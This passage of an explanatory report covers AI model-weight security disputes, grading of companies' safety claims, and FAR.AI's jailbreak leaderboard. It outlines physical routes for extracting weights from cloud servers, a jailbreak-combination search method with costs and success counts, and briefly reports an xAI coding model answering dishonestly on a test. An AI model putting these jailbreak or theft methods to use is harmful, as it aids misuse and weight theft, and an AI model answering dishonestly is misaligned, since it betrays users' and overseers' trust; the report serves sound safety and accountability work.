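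He cared about whether the policy meant "anything at all". If it did not, he wanted people to know, so they could push for governance that does not depend on companies keeping their promises. He did not call the hosting arrangements reckless, and he was not sure that good security at Anthropic would be good for the world, since a company that expects rivals to steal its models has less reason to spend heavily on racing ahead.

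### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, commented under the post that ASL-3 protections extend to all of the company's deployment environments, including the cloud. He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the deployments Habryka named, and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

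Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. If so, he wrote, Anthropic was in compliance, at least on everything except the postscript. According to Habryka, Clinton replied very briefly that the May 2025 revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added some off-the-record comments. This reply weakens the first answer, because applying ASL-3 in every data centre helps against a host's executives only if ASL-3 covers them, and the reply implies that it does not.

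Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, made that defence in public. He wrote that the May revision put the scenario out of scope, and this was a separate point from Clinton's about security at cloud partners. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

The dispute now depended on who counts as an insider. Habryka took the word to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He argued that another company's staff do not become Anthropic's insiders just because Anthropic ships weights to them. If they did, he argued, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to any competitor's chief executive, ask them not to use the weights, and still comply with its policy.

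Karnofsky looked up "insider risk" and found a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that seemed to support a broader meaning. He thought people with authorised access form a natural group. It is hard to protect anything from them, and doing so gains relatively little because a company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vet its members.

The policy's wording favours Habryka. Anthropic attached the footnote about insiders to the words "internal employees", and its changelog explained the exclusion by referring to the small number of "employees" who might be able to steal a model. That explanation is hard to apply to the hosts' staff, since Anthropic neither hires them nor controls how many of them can reach the machines. The RAND report on securing weights is less clear. One passage gives company employees as an example of an insider threat, which leaves room for other kinds,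 but a participant in the thread who searched the report found that it mentions only employees almost everywhere else.

Habryka also relied on the reactions of between five and fifteen people he had talked to, many with at least some background in cybersecurity. He reported that nobody outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's definition natural, and he got answers supporting his view from the language models he consulted, including Claude. This was an informal poll by one side of the argument, and Habryka gave only a 75 percent chance that a neutral judge would prefer his reading. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was the unusual one, "though not confident either".

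### Why the second reading reopens the question

Habryka next estimated that the exclusion covered some 2,000 to 3,000 people, whom Karnofsky's definition counted as sophisticated insiders. He and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100. Both ranges are personal guesses. The lower one may be too low even if only Anthropic's own staff count, because Greenblatt had thought the exclusion might cover a high fraction of them.

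Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He thought fewer people outside Anthropic than inside it would meet the definition. Habryka pointed out that the footnote covers access to "systems that process model weights", which data centre managers can have without permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights and that, even after asking around, he did not know why the footnote was worded differently.

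A manager at a Google data centre might be able to get to the machines but have no permission to handle the weights. If the test is access to the machines, and a host's staff can be insiders, the manager is a sophisticated insider, whom Anthropic has not promised to stop. If the test is authorised access to the weights, the manager is either a basic insider or an outsider. Anthropic promised "robust controls" against basic insiders, and the standard also covers corporate espionage, which includes an outsider stealing for a rival company. Under Karnofsky's second reading, Anthropic must protect the weights from this manager, and it cannot use the exclusion for sophisticated insiders to avoid the question of whether its defences would work.

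Karnofsky and Habryka made different guesses on that question, neither of which is strong evidence. Karnofsky guessed that people who can log in to the same machines but lack authorised access would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, though he was "not personally confident" of this. Habryka's best guess, based on a few dozen hours of thought and a decent familiarity with security, was that many senior people at Google could do it without much trouble.

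The most senior executives are harder to classify. Habryka wondered whether Anthropic considered Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, or Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to have authorised access simply because their companies operate the machines. If so, he thought, Anthropic would not object if they downloaded Claude and studied how it was built. Karnofsky answered that leaving an attacker out of ASL-3 does not mean Anthropic would overlook a theft by that person. Habryka accepted the distinction but still believed that the policy excluded hundreds, or perhaps only tens, of people outside Anthropic who had both the opportunity and a motive to steal the weights, and that readers could not have known this from the text. The two ended the exchange without agreeing on whether Anthropic was meeting its commitment.

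### How likely a theft would be

Habryka did not expect one of the cloud companies to steal Claude. He put the chance that at least one of them had an espionage team capable of it at about 50 percent, and the chance that one would decide within the next year that trying to steal a competitor's weights was worth the risk at about 6 percent. He presented both figures as guesses and offered no data for them.

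Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur who argued with Habryka on Twitter, thought the danger was close to zero. He said that Microsoft would lose far more from getting caught than it could gain, and that the executives responsible would probably go to prison. Habryka answered that executives under pressure do sometimes commit crimes that could ruin their companies. He cited Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, where he thought the company had much less to gain.

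Hodak's objection affects how much the weakness matters, but has little bearing on whether Anthropic kept its promise. The policy lists attackers by type and makes no exception for those who are unlikely to try. The overall test gives Anthropic some leeway, because it requires protection against "most attackers' attempts" and three companies are a small share of the world's potential corporate spies. But these three run the machines, and all of them develop their own AI models, so it would be odd for Anthropic to exclude them from a promise about corporate espionage without mentioning it.

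Karnofsky cared less about this than Habryka did because, for models at the ASL-3 level, his main concern was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. He thought security that stopped most opportunistic attackers would be enough to contain that threat, and that a theft by Google or Amazon would not add much to it, though it might with more capable models. Habryka called this reasonable and thought it was fine not to defend against major American competitors, but he objected that Anthropic had published a policy that promised more.

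### Whether physical access is enough

In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's note, Dave Kasten had already challenged Habryka's claim that an espionage team could get the weights out. He objected that the critics had named no specific kind of attack and had not considered cloud companies' existing defences. As he understood it, the weights ran inside locked-down hardware that received decryption keys only when needed, in buildings designed to limit what any employee could do. These companies also host classified computing for the US government. Kasten said he was very willing to believe that Anthropic was doing too little, but he wanted a reason to think that these defences would fail.

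Habryka replied with a scenario in which an Amazon executive decides to get a copy of Claude and people go to a server that is running it. They either tamper with the hardware until it writes the unencrypted weights to storage or read the weights off the connection between the processor and its memory. The government's classified computing did not reassure him, because he believed that Claude ran in normal Amazon data centres. He offered to bet at two to one on what an independent expert would conclude. He also said that one or two Anthropic employees had not reacted as if they thought the company was safe from senior people at its hosts, though he acknowledged that they were not up to date on its security.

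His main documentary evidence was Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide for running a model on a cloud company's machines without having to trust that company. Pattern Labs, a security firm, has since changed its name to Irregular. In outline, the design works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before storing them with the cloud company.
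2. The cloud company starts a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the hardware hides even from the machine's own operating system.
3. The hardware issues a signed record of the program running there.
4. A key server checks the record and releases the decryption key only to an approved program.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the isolated area and runs the model.

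A system like this would block the simplest versions of Habryka's attack. If the host sent a copy of Claude to a machine running the wrong program, the key server would not release the key. Someone tapping the connection to memory would get encrypted data, provided the encryption covered that connection.

The paper does not reveal whether Anthropic uses such a system. Habryka inferred from its framing and timing that the data centres holding Claude did not yet follow all of its recommendations, and he thought most of the recommendations were not standard practice. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic described a design and did not audit any data centre. They reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell products with some of the necessary guarantees. They also linked the technology to RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, as Irregular did when it announced the paper. ASL-3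 is closer to SL3, so Anthropic could lack much of what the paper recommends without breaching ASL-3.

Other passages support Habryka's view that physical access is dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks among the risks that remain in the underlying hardware, including "cold boot" attacks, in which a thief restarts a machine and recovers data left in its memory. The weights must also travel to separate AI chips, and if those chips have no isolation of their own, data may reach them unencrypted, an arrangement they call "not airtight". They also warn that a cloud company that runs the key server could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights itself, in which case an executive might not need anyone to open a server to get them.

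The most specific counterevidence is Amazon's Nitro System, which a participant in the thread under Habryka's post pointed to. Amazon designed it so that no employee, even one with the highest privileges, has any way to access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the same review, and note that such restrictions are usually hard for outsiders to check.

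Habryka first wrote that data centre executives could more or less walk up to the machines and probably log in. He later conceded that "You can't just walk up", but still argued that a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to the hardware could get the weights from a typical rack. Nitro makes theft by one employee much less plausible. The findings quoted in the thread cover only one of the three hosts, and they do not cover a team that takes machines apart with management's approval.

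Kasten was right that Habryka had not shown a working attack on Claude's actual protections. Habryka could hardly have done so, because Anthropic has not published what they are, and he allowed that the company might have negotiated better terms than other customers get. He makes a good case that the promise covers the cloud companies, but a weaker one that the defences would fail. The policy puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, which must make an affirmative case in its Safeguards Report and document how models hosted by partners meet the standard. Anthropic has not released that material, which would be a better answer to Habryka than anything in the thread if it deals with a host's own management.

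### Whether Anthropic has clarified the term since

Karnofsky said he would press for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the wording. Habryka suggested three remedies, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major compute providers, a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least a clear definition of "insider".

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the footnote. The exclusion reappeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first report under the new policy. The report still defines sophisticated insiders by their standing or on-request access to the machines that handle the weights. It does not specify whose staff count as insiders or adopt Karnofsky's narrower reading about authorised access to the weights. Anthropic kept corporate espionage among the threats ASL-3 covers and made no exception for its hosts.

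Anthropic also changed its reason for excluding sophisticated insiders. In May 2025 it argued that its models did not warrant protection against them, but in the Risk Report it wrote that defending against them would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". If the cloud companies' executives are sophisticated insiders, Anthropic has in effect accepted Habryka's technical claim about them while denying that it promised to protect against them. If they are not, Anthropic did promise to protect against them, and its admission about sophisticated insiders does not apply.

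The same report strengthens the claim about where Claude runs. Anthropic lists the commercial cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where customers can use Claude Opus 4.6, a model that requires ASL-3 protection. It lists Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds only for Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The entries do not describe the hardware behind these services, so they do not rule out special protections.

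Anthropic lists physical attacks among the threats its security programme addresses, but none of the ten notable controls it describes would clearly restrict the management of a company hosting the weights. Several govern Anthropic's own employees and their devices. Another stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, but it relies on the cloud provider's own policy enforcement system. The public version omits some material for safety reasons.

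The policy also leaves the meaning of "insider" unclear. Its changelog records no clarification up to version 3.4, in July 2026. In its recommendations for much more capable models, Anthropic refers to "malicious employees and other insiders", which implies that some insiders are not employees. But when describing whom a developer's internal controls should restrict, it mentions only employees and contractors.

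The policy now reflects Karnofsky's view of the risk. For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of weapons, the recommended security now consists of "precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights". That is close to what he had told Habryka was sufficient, and it leaves out a data centre executive ordering the theft of a rival's model, which would not be opportunistic. However, the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic still says separately that its own ASL-3 protections cover corporate espionage.

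## Reading published reports against the claims they support

Greenblatt and Habryka tested Anthropic's claims against the wording of its own policy. Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch took a simpler approach that works for any company. In August 2025 he compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI on whether their published reports gave readers good reason to believe their safeguard claims.

He had already asked this about an older kind of claim, that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he announced AI Safety Claims Analysis, a website for such criticisms, and wrote that he tentatively planned to cover safeguards too, now that a company was relying on them. In a later post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he complained that nothing held companies accountable for running or interpreting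 their tests well. He wanted them to publish their results, explain their interpretations and state what would change their minds.

### The evidence for four companies' claims

The table gives Stein-Perlman's verdicts from *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

| Company | Published on misuse safeguards | Verdict | Published on security | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A plan built around classifiers, with test results | Decent evidence of robustness, but not a complete argument for safety | The attackers it means to stop, and some of its controls | Adequate if true, but the exclusion of insiders is dubious |
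| OpenAI | A similar plan, with test results | Much the same, though Anthropic's evidence is better | That it has sufficiently minimised the risk | Nothing substantive; he guessed slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | A short description of several layers of defence | Almost no information | That its security is in line with SL2 | Credible, but too low |
| xAI | That it uses filters, and that Grok 4 answers 0 to 1 percent of harmful requests | Dubious | That it can stop "a motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible, and xAI gives no justification |

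Even where the misuse safeguards looked adequate, he could not tell whether the companies always kept them on. A classifier's test score doesn't measure how much of a company's traffic passes through it.

He used SL3 as the bar for security because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. He thought real assurance would take SL5, but that even a safety-minded company shouldn't build it alone, partly because less careful competitors would rush ahead. He also pointed out that a state might steal a model and then sell it, publish it or store it carelessly, a risk the companies avoid discussing. A developer that worries only about terrorists may therefore still have to stop much more capable thieves. This is a problem for Karnofsky's view that stopping opportunistic theft is enough for models at the ASL-3 level.

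Stein-Perlman did not think 2025 models were very dangerous. He expected almost all the risk to come from later ones, and examined the current claims mainly to find out whether the companies were honest, open and on track.

### False claims, unsupported claims and low standards

His verdicts mix several kinds of failure. A claim is false if it conflicts with the facts, and to show this a critic needs evidence about the safeguards themselves, such as a theft or a filter that lets through what it should block. A claim is unsupported if the company gives no good reason to believe it. It may still be true, and the company can fix the problem by publishing evidence. A claim can also be true and well supported while the standard it refers to is too low for the danger. In that case the standard has to change, and more evidence won't help.

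Google DeepMind's claim about security is of this last kind. The 20-page *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers the security of the weights in one sentence. According to that sentence, the protections are in line with SL2, the level that the company's framework requires for models that pass its first CBRN threshold. Stein-Perlman found this "totally credible" despite the lack of any justification. But SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professionals, not the cybercrime syndicates that worried him. His disagreement with DeepMind is mainly about how well a company should guard a model that might help someone cause mass casualties, rather than about the facts. DeepMind had not decided whether Deep Think had crossed the threshold, but this doesn't justify stopping at SL2, since its framework would have required no more even if the model had.

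The sentence sets a minimum, and Google's actual security may be much better than SL2. Ranking companies by the attackers they claim to stop would put xAI above Google, an order Stein-Perlman thought very unlikely to be correct.

His verdict on DeepMind's misuse safeguards is a little harsh. The model card describes an automated system that flags suspicious use after the fact, specialists who review what it flags, and penalties for abusive accounts. It also mentions red teams that test the safeguards against universal jailbreaks. But the defence that should block dangerous answers as they are generated appears only as "model-level and system-level interventions", and the card gives no figures on how often attacks succeed. DeepMind argued in an internal safety case that the safeguards were sufficient, and its own Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed that case before the launch. The public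 got a much fuller account of the model's capabilities, including an exercise in which 15 experts judged how far it would help an attacker.

DeepMind had faced a similar complaint over an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covers criticism of a late safety report and of a "minimal" model card that lacked substantive detail about outside testing. A spokesperson replied that the company stood by its reporting and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. The reply does not cover what those testers found.

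OpenAI's security claim is hard to classify. It doesn't specify any attackers, so an outsider could hardly show that OpenAI has failed to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of theft. A vague claim like this is safer for a company than a specific one like xAI's, but less informative.

### xAI's claims

Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests. The company did not answer Fortune's questions. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said it had done some testing, which does not contradict the report that it had published none.

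The following month xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework and claimed that its security was "sufficient to prevent" a motivated non-state actor from stealing "critical model information". Taken literally, this goes further than Anthropic's promise, which excludes some insiders and non-state groups. The framework describes no measure that protects the weights.

In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman argued that few technology companies are as secure as xAI claimed to be, and that xAI had given no sign of being an exception. On the day xAI made the claim, news came out that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A week later its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that an engineer had stolen the company's entire code repository. Stein-Perlman thought this shouldn't be possible at a company with the security xAI claimed,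 since an outside group could do the same by hacking or recruiting an employee.

Neither incident shows that anyone could have taken the weights. The conversations were user data, and a company can let many engineers read its code while restricting access to its models. The stolen code is the stronger evidence, because xAI did not define "critical model information" and the phrase could easily include code. Together the incidents make the claim hard to believe, but they don't prove it false. Stein-Perlman suggested several ways for xAI to support it:

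- let an auditor examine its security and comment publicly, without revealing sensitive details
- publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, with the sensitive parts removed
- at the very least, explain why it believes the claim

The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports results from xAI's misuse tests. xAI gave the model thousands of harmful requests in several languages and had another model grade the answers. Grok 4 answered almost none of them, and at most 1 percent when xAI added a jailbreak. These figures don't show whether xAI met its own one-in-20 standard, because that standard applies to a separate set of questions, for which xAI did not report a result.

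The test was also easier for the safeguards than real misuse would be, because every request showed "clear intent" to commit a crime, which somebody planning an attack would probably hide. An average over a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a determined user. As Stein-Perlman noted, a person who finds one universal jailbreak can use it every time, however many others fail. He found no sign that xAI had red-teamed its safeguards or had a plan for noticing and fixing new jailbreaks.

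About a week after xAI published these documents, he found that Grok 4 still complied with a direct request for detailed instructions for making sarin. xAI's framework lists the production of Schedule 1 chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which include sarin, among the steps its models must not help with in detail. That makes it unlikely that the filters were deliberately narrow, a possibility he had allowed in his August comparison. Of the criticisms in that comparison, this one comes closest to showing that a claim is false, though it rests on one person's report of one request. By the time he published his longer critique, the model was refusing.

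Stein-Perlman noticed that xAI also edited the model card within two days of publishing it, removing a reference to the UK AI Security Institute as the outside tester of Grok 4's hacking abilities. xAI kept the date at the top and the conclusion it had drawn from outside testing, so readers of the later version cannot tell whose test the conclusion depends on.

xAI does not appear to have answered these criticisms in public, but it has changed what it claims. In December 2025 xAI (2025) repeated the sentence about theft in a new framework and added that it encrypts the weights, restricts access by role and monitors for unauthorised transfers. In the version of June 2026, xAI (2026) no longer claims that its security is sufficient to stop anyone in particular. It cites NIST 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive government information, and SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which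 an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. It also promises to keep a written list of the attackers its measures are designed to stop, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. The list is longer than before, but "designed" to stop an attacker is a much weaker claim than "sufficient to prevent" a theft. The audits come closer to the evidence Stein-Perlman wanted, though neither standard was written for model weights and the framework does not include any findings.

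### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Stein-Perlman last updated his website in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so his verdicts apply to the claims of that summer. The index, now in its fourth edition, is much broader. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six categories, from tests of dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers.

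The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai responded. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies. Each expert gave letter grades for whole categories, using a fixed standard rather than comparing companies, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Not every expert graded every category. The institute averaged the grades within each category, then averaged the categories. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

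| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | F |

The other four companies got an F for risk assessment and a D- or an F for safety frameworks. OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in the report's text but a C in its table. The C is consistent with how the institute converted the other companies' scores.

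The panel's comments on safety frameworks often concern who decides whether safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the internal group that reviews them. At Google DeepMind, reviewers saw no clear decision-making authority. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI has not defined who has the authority to enforce them. Stein-Perlman had found an example in August 2025, when xAI released a coding model that answered dishonestly 71.9 percent of the time on a test where xAI's framework set a limit of 50 percent.

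The panel's reviewers credited Google DeepMind for tying each capability threshold to one of RAND's security levels. This gives DeepMind a clear standard, but the standard may still be too weak. The level for the CBRN threshold is now "SL2+", little different from the one Stein-Perlman considered too low. The framework also follows RAND's goals and principles rather than the specific measures RAND lists for each level.

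### Weakened pledges and the companies' replies

The panel's most widely reported finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Some of this predates 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Stein-Perlman quoted this clause in his comparison, along with a Google DeepMind clause that made that company's measures depend on what other companies do. Both clauses were in force when the companies first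 claimed to have adequate safeguards. xAI, which is not among the four, had promised little that it could weaken. The framework the panel graded allowed it to release a model when the expected benefits outweighed the risks that a benchmark had identified.

In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks a C and Google DeepMind's a D+. A year later all three had better grades, although the panel thought the companies' promises had become weaker. The scores are averages from a few people, and the panel had gained a member, so small changes may mean little. But the companies had also published fuller frameworks, and reviewers may have given them credit for the detail.

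The companies have said little in public about their grades. Mistral, a French developer that came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises companies that publish their weights. It argued that its customers can build in whatever controls they need and that outsiders can examine its models. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it does not address deliberate misuse, since a customer who wants a weapon will not add the controls.

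Axios also cautioned that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Their views probably affect how harsh the grades are overall more than how the companies rank.

### Secrecy and the limits of scorecards

The index is least informative about security. The institute says it "cannot assess" what companies spend on protecting their model weights because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that the companies' official reports are truthful. The index includes general benchmarks of resistance to misuse, but none of its indicators tests whether a developer's safeguards against biological weapons meet the developer's own standard.

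Some of the report's strongest language concerns control over far more powerful systems. In its category on existential safety, it describes several companies' efforts, including Anthropic's classifiers, as "entirely inadequate". In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) similarly concluded that even the best companies lacked "concrete safeguards". Neither statement is a finding that the classifiers fail to block help with known weapons. The overall grades are also a poor guide to whether safeguards block such help. For example, xAI's F partly reflects its failing grade for current harms, where reviewers cited sexualised images of minors made with Grok.

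For xAI, the evidence was also out of date, which makes it a weak basis for judging what the company does now. The grading sheets cite xAI's August 2025 framework, which the company had replaced in December, and assess Grok 4.1 rather than Grok 4.20, whose system card came out in April 2026. The December framework differed little on safeguards, so using the older version probably did not lower xAI's grade much.

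A company that leaves its security measures out of a published report may have weak ones or may not want to help thieves, and the institute admits that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. How much an omission counts against a company depends on what is missing. Companies have good reason to withhold network diagrams and the exact settings of a classifier, which could help an attacker. Naming the kinds of attackers a company can stop, or publishing an auditor's overall conclusion, reveals very little, so secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving those out. OpenAI's failure to name any attackers therefore counts against it more than Anthropic's redactions count against Anthropic.

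Scorecards can reward disclosure rather than protection. A company with mediocre security and a long report might outscore one with excellent security and no public account of it. Counting criticisms tends to penalize disclosure, because companies that publish less give their critics less to work with. Greenblatt could compare two versions of Anthropic's security standard only because Anthropic had published both.

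### Disclosure in 2026

Developers now publish more about what their models can do. The institute's grading sheets describe detailed biology and chemistry tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI also reports evaluations by SecureBio and the US government's testing centre, and a bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology. Google DeepMind publishes a separate report on its safety framework alongside its model cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists CBRN weapons among the areas it assesses, whereas the Grok 4 card left out radiological and nuclear capabilities.

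Meta has joined the companies whose safety claims depend on safeguards. It reported that its model Muse Spark posed a "high" chemical and biological risk without protections and a "moderate or lower" risk with them. The sheets record no comparable assessment for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, and give no details of one for Z.ai's.

Most of this improvement is in the part of the reports that now matters less. As Stein-Perlman said of xAI, the quality of a company's biology tests hardly matters once the company accepts that its model may be dangerous and relies on safeguards. Readers then need to know how often attacks get through, how much traffic the safeguards cover and who could steal the weights. The 2026 index found little more to assess about protection against weight theft than Stein-Perlman had. The panel also found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent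 review of its evaluations, and that some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay their outside testers.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A company can meet those requirements without reporting how its classifiers perform against a skilled attacker.

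## Outside attempts to break the misuse safeguards

Anyone with an account can attack a deployed model and measure how often the attacks succeed, without relying on the developer to publish that rate. FAR.AI, an AI research non-profit, tested four developers' flagship models this way in the summer of 2026. Two of the models withstood every attack, but FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the other two.

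### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The team used each developer's API, so its requests were subject to both the developer's filters and the model's refusal training. No developer controlled the test, though FAR.AI showed the companies an unredacted report before publication. FAR.AI had also worked with OpenAI on testing GPT-5, according to its post *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

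The team catalogued 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

Each combination had to extract answers to harmful requests, which the team calls attacker goals. The 360 requests are divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical questions, reviewed by outside specialists, that are dangerous whatever the asker's motive. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly all the requests. With ten tries at each, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360, and the other models answered at most one each.

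The team first tested each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it again succeeded on at least half, on the full set of 72. They called it a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least three-quarters (54) of the 72. An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders all rated it helpful and relevant and found that it contained enough of the targeted harmful content.

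| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost for one attacker: chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
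| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The first three rows count jailbreaks that are universal in at least one domain. The comparison did not favour the two strong models, because the team first screened them at a lower reasoning setting than the others, and a lower setting usually makes a model easier to break.

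The biology row matters most for ASL-3, and all four models withstood the attacks in that domain. This was new for xAI, since expert combinations had produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against its previous model, Grok 4.3. Google concentrated its filtering on biology. With no jailbreak applied, its filters stopped nearly every biology request before Gemini answered, but almost none in the other four domains.

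FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explained the pattern in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. He said developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and safeguards take about a year to refine. He added that harmful questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has industrial uses.

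The biology result is less certain than the rest. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 24 percent of real successes overall and 33 percent in biology. At the biology rate, a combination that worked on all 72 biology requests could score about 67 percent and fail the test. The graders did pass ten combinations on Grok 4.3, so the misses were not spread evenly, but the graders may have missed some universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini. This is less likely for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the staff found no real successes among 200 answers from two of the companies' earlier models.

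FAR.AI turned the catalogue into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found combination of these techniques can reliably extract practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to techniques outside the catalogue. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which require more resources but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

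F5, a security vendor, also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest and Grok 4.5 lowest in *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026). But Franco (2026), in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is compatible with FAR.AI's findings, since FAR.AI tested a fixed list of attacks and did not keep working on a model that resisted them.

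### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The team calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,650 on the random search on Grok 4.5 (63 × $58) and about $5,000 on Gemini (18 × $278).

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and an average says little about how soon the first will turn up. For the estimates by domain, Timm and colleagues therefore imagined an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first that proves universal:

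cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried per success × correction for near-copies

The price per attempt comes from the developer's API charges, and the number of attempts depends on how the attacker tests. Confirming that a jailbreak is universal takes 103 attempts, the smallest sample that gives an 80 percent chance of recognising a jailbreak with an 85 percent success rate and a 5 percent risk of accepting one with a 75 percent success rate.

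A sensible attacker first tries each combination eight times and drops it if more than half of those attempts fail. Combinations that pass this screening get another 95 attempts, for a total of 103. If one in ten passes, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per combination. Without the screening, the median cost across the five domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini.

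The third term is the number of combinations tested divided by the number expected to pass both rounds. As a rough guide, 63 successes in 1,000 means trying about 16 combinations for each one that works, and 18 in 1,000 means about 56. The last term raises the estimate when the successes are variations on one idea, because a random search is then less likely to find one early.

If no combination works, the denominator of the third term is zero and the cost becomes infinite. The team avoids this with a standard statistical rule. If a share *p* of all combinations would work, the chance that *n* tested combinations all fail is roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. A failed search through 1,000 combinations therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate above three in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 333 combinations on average,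 which the team estimates would cost $14,200.

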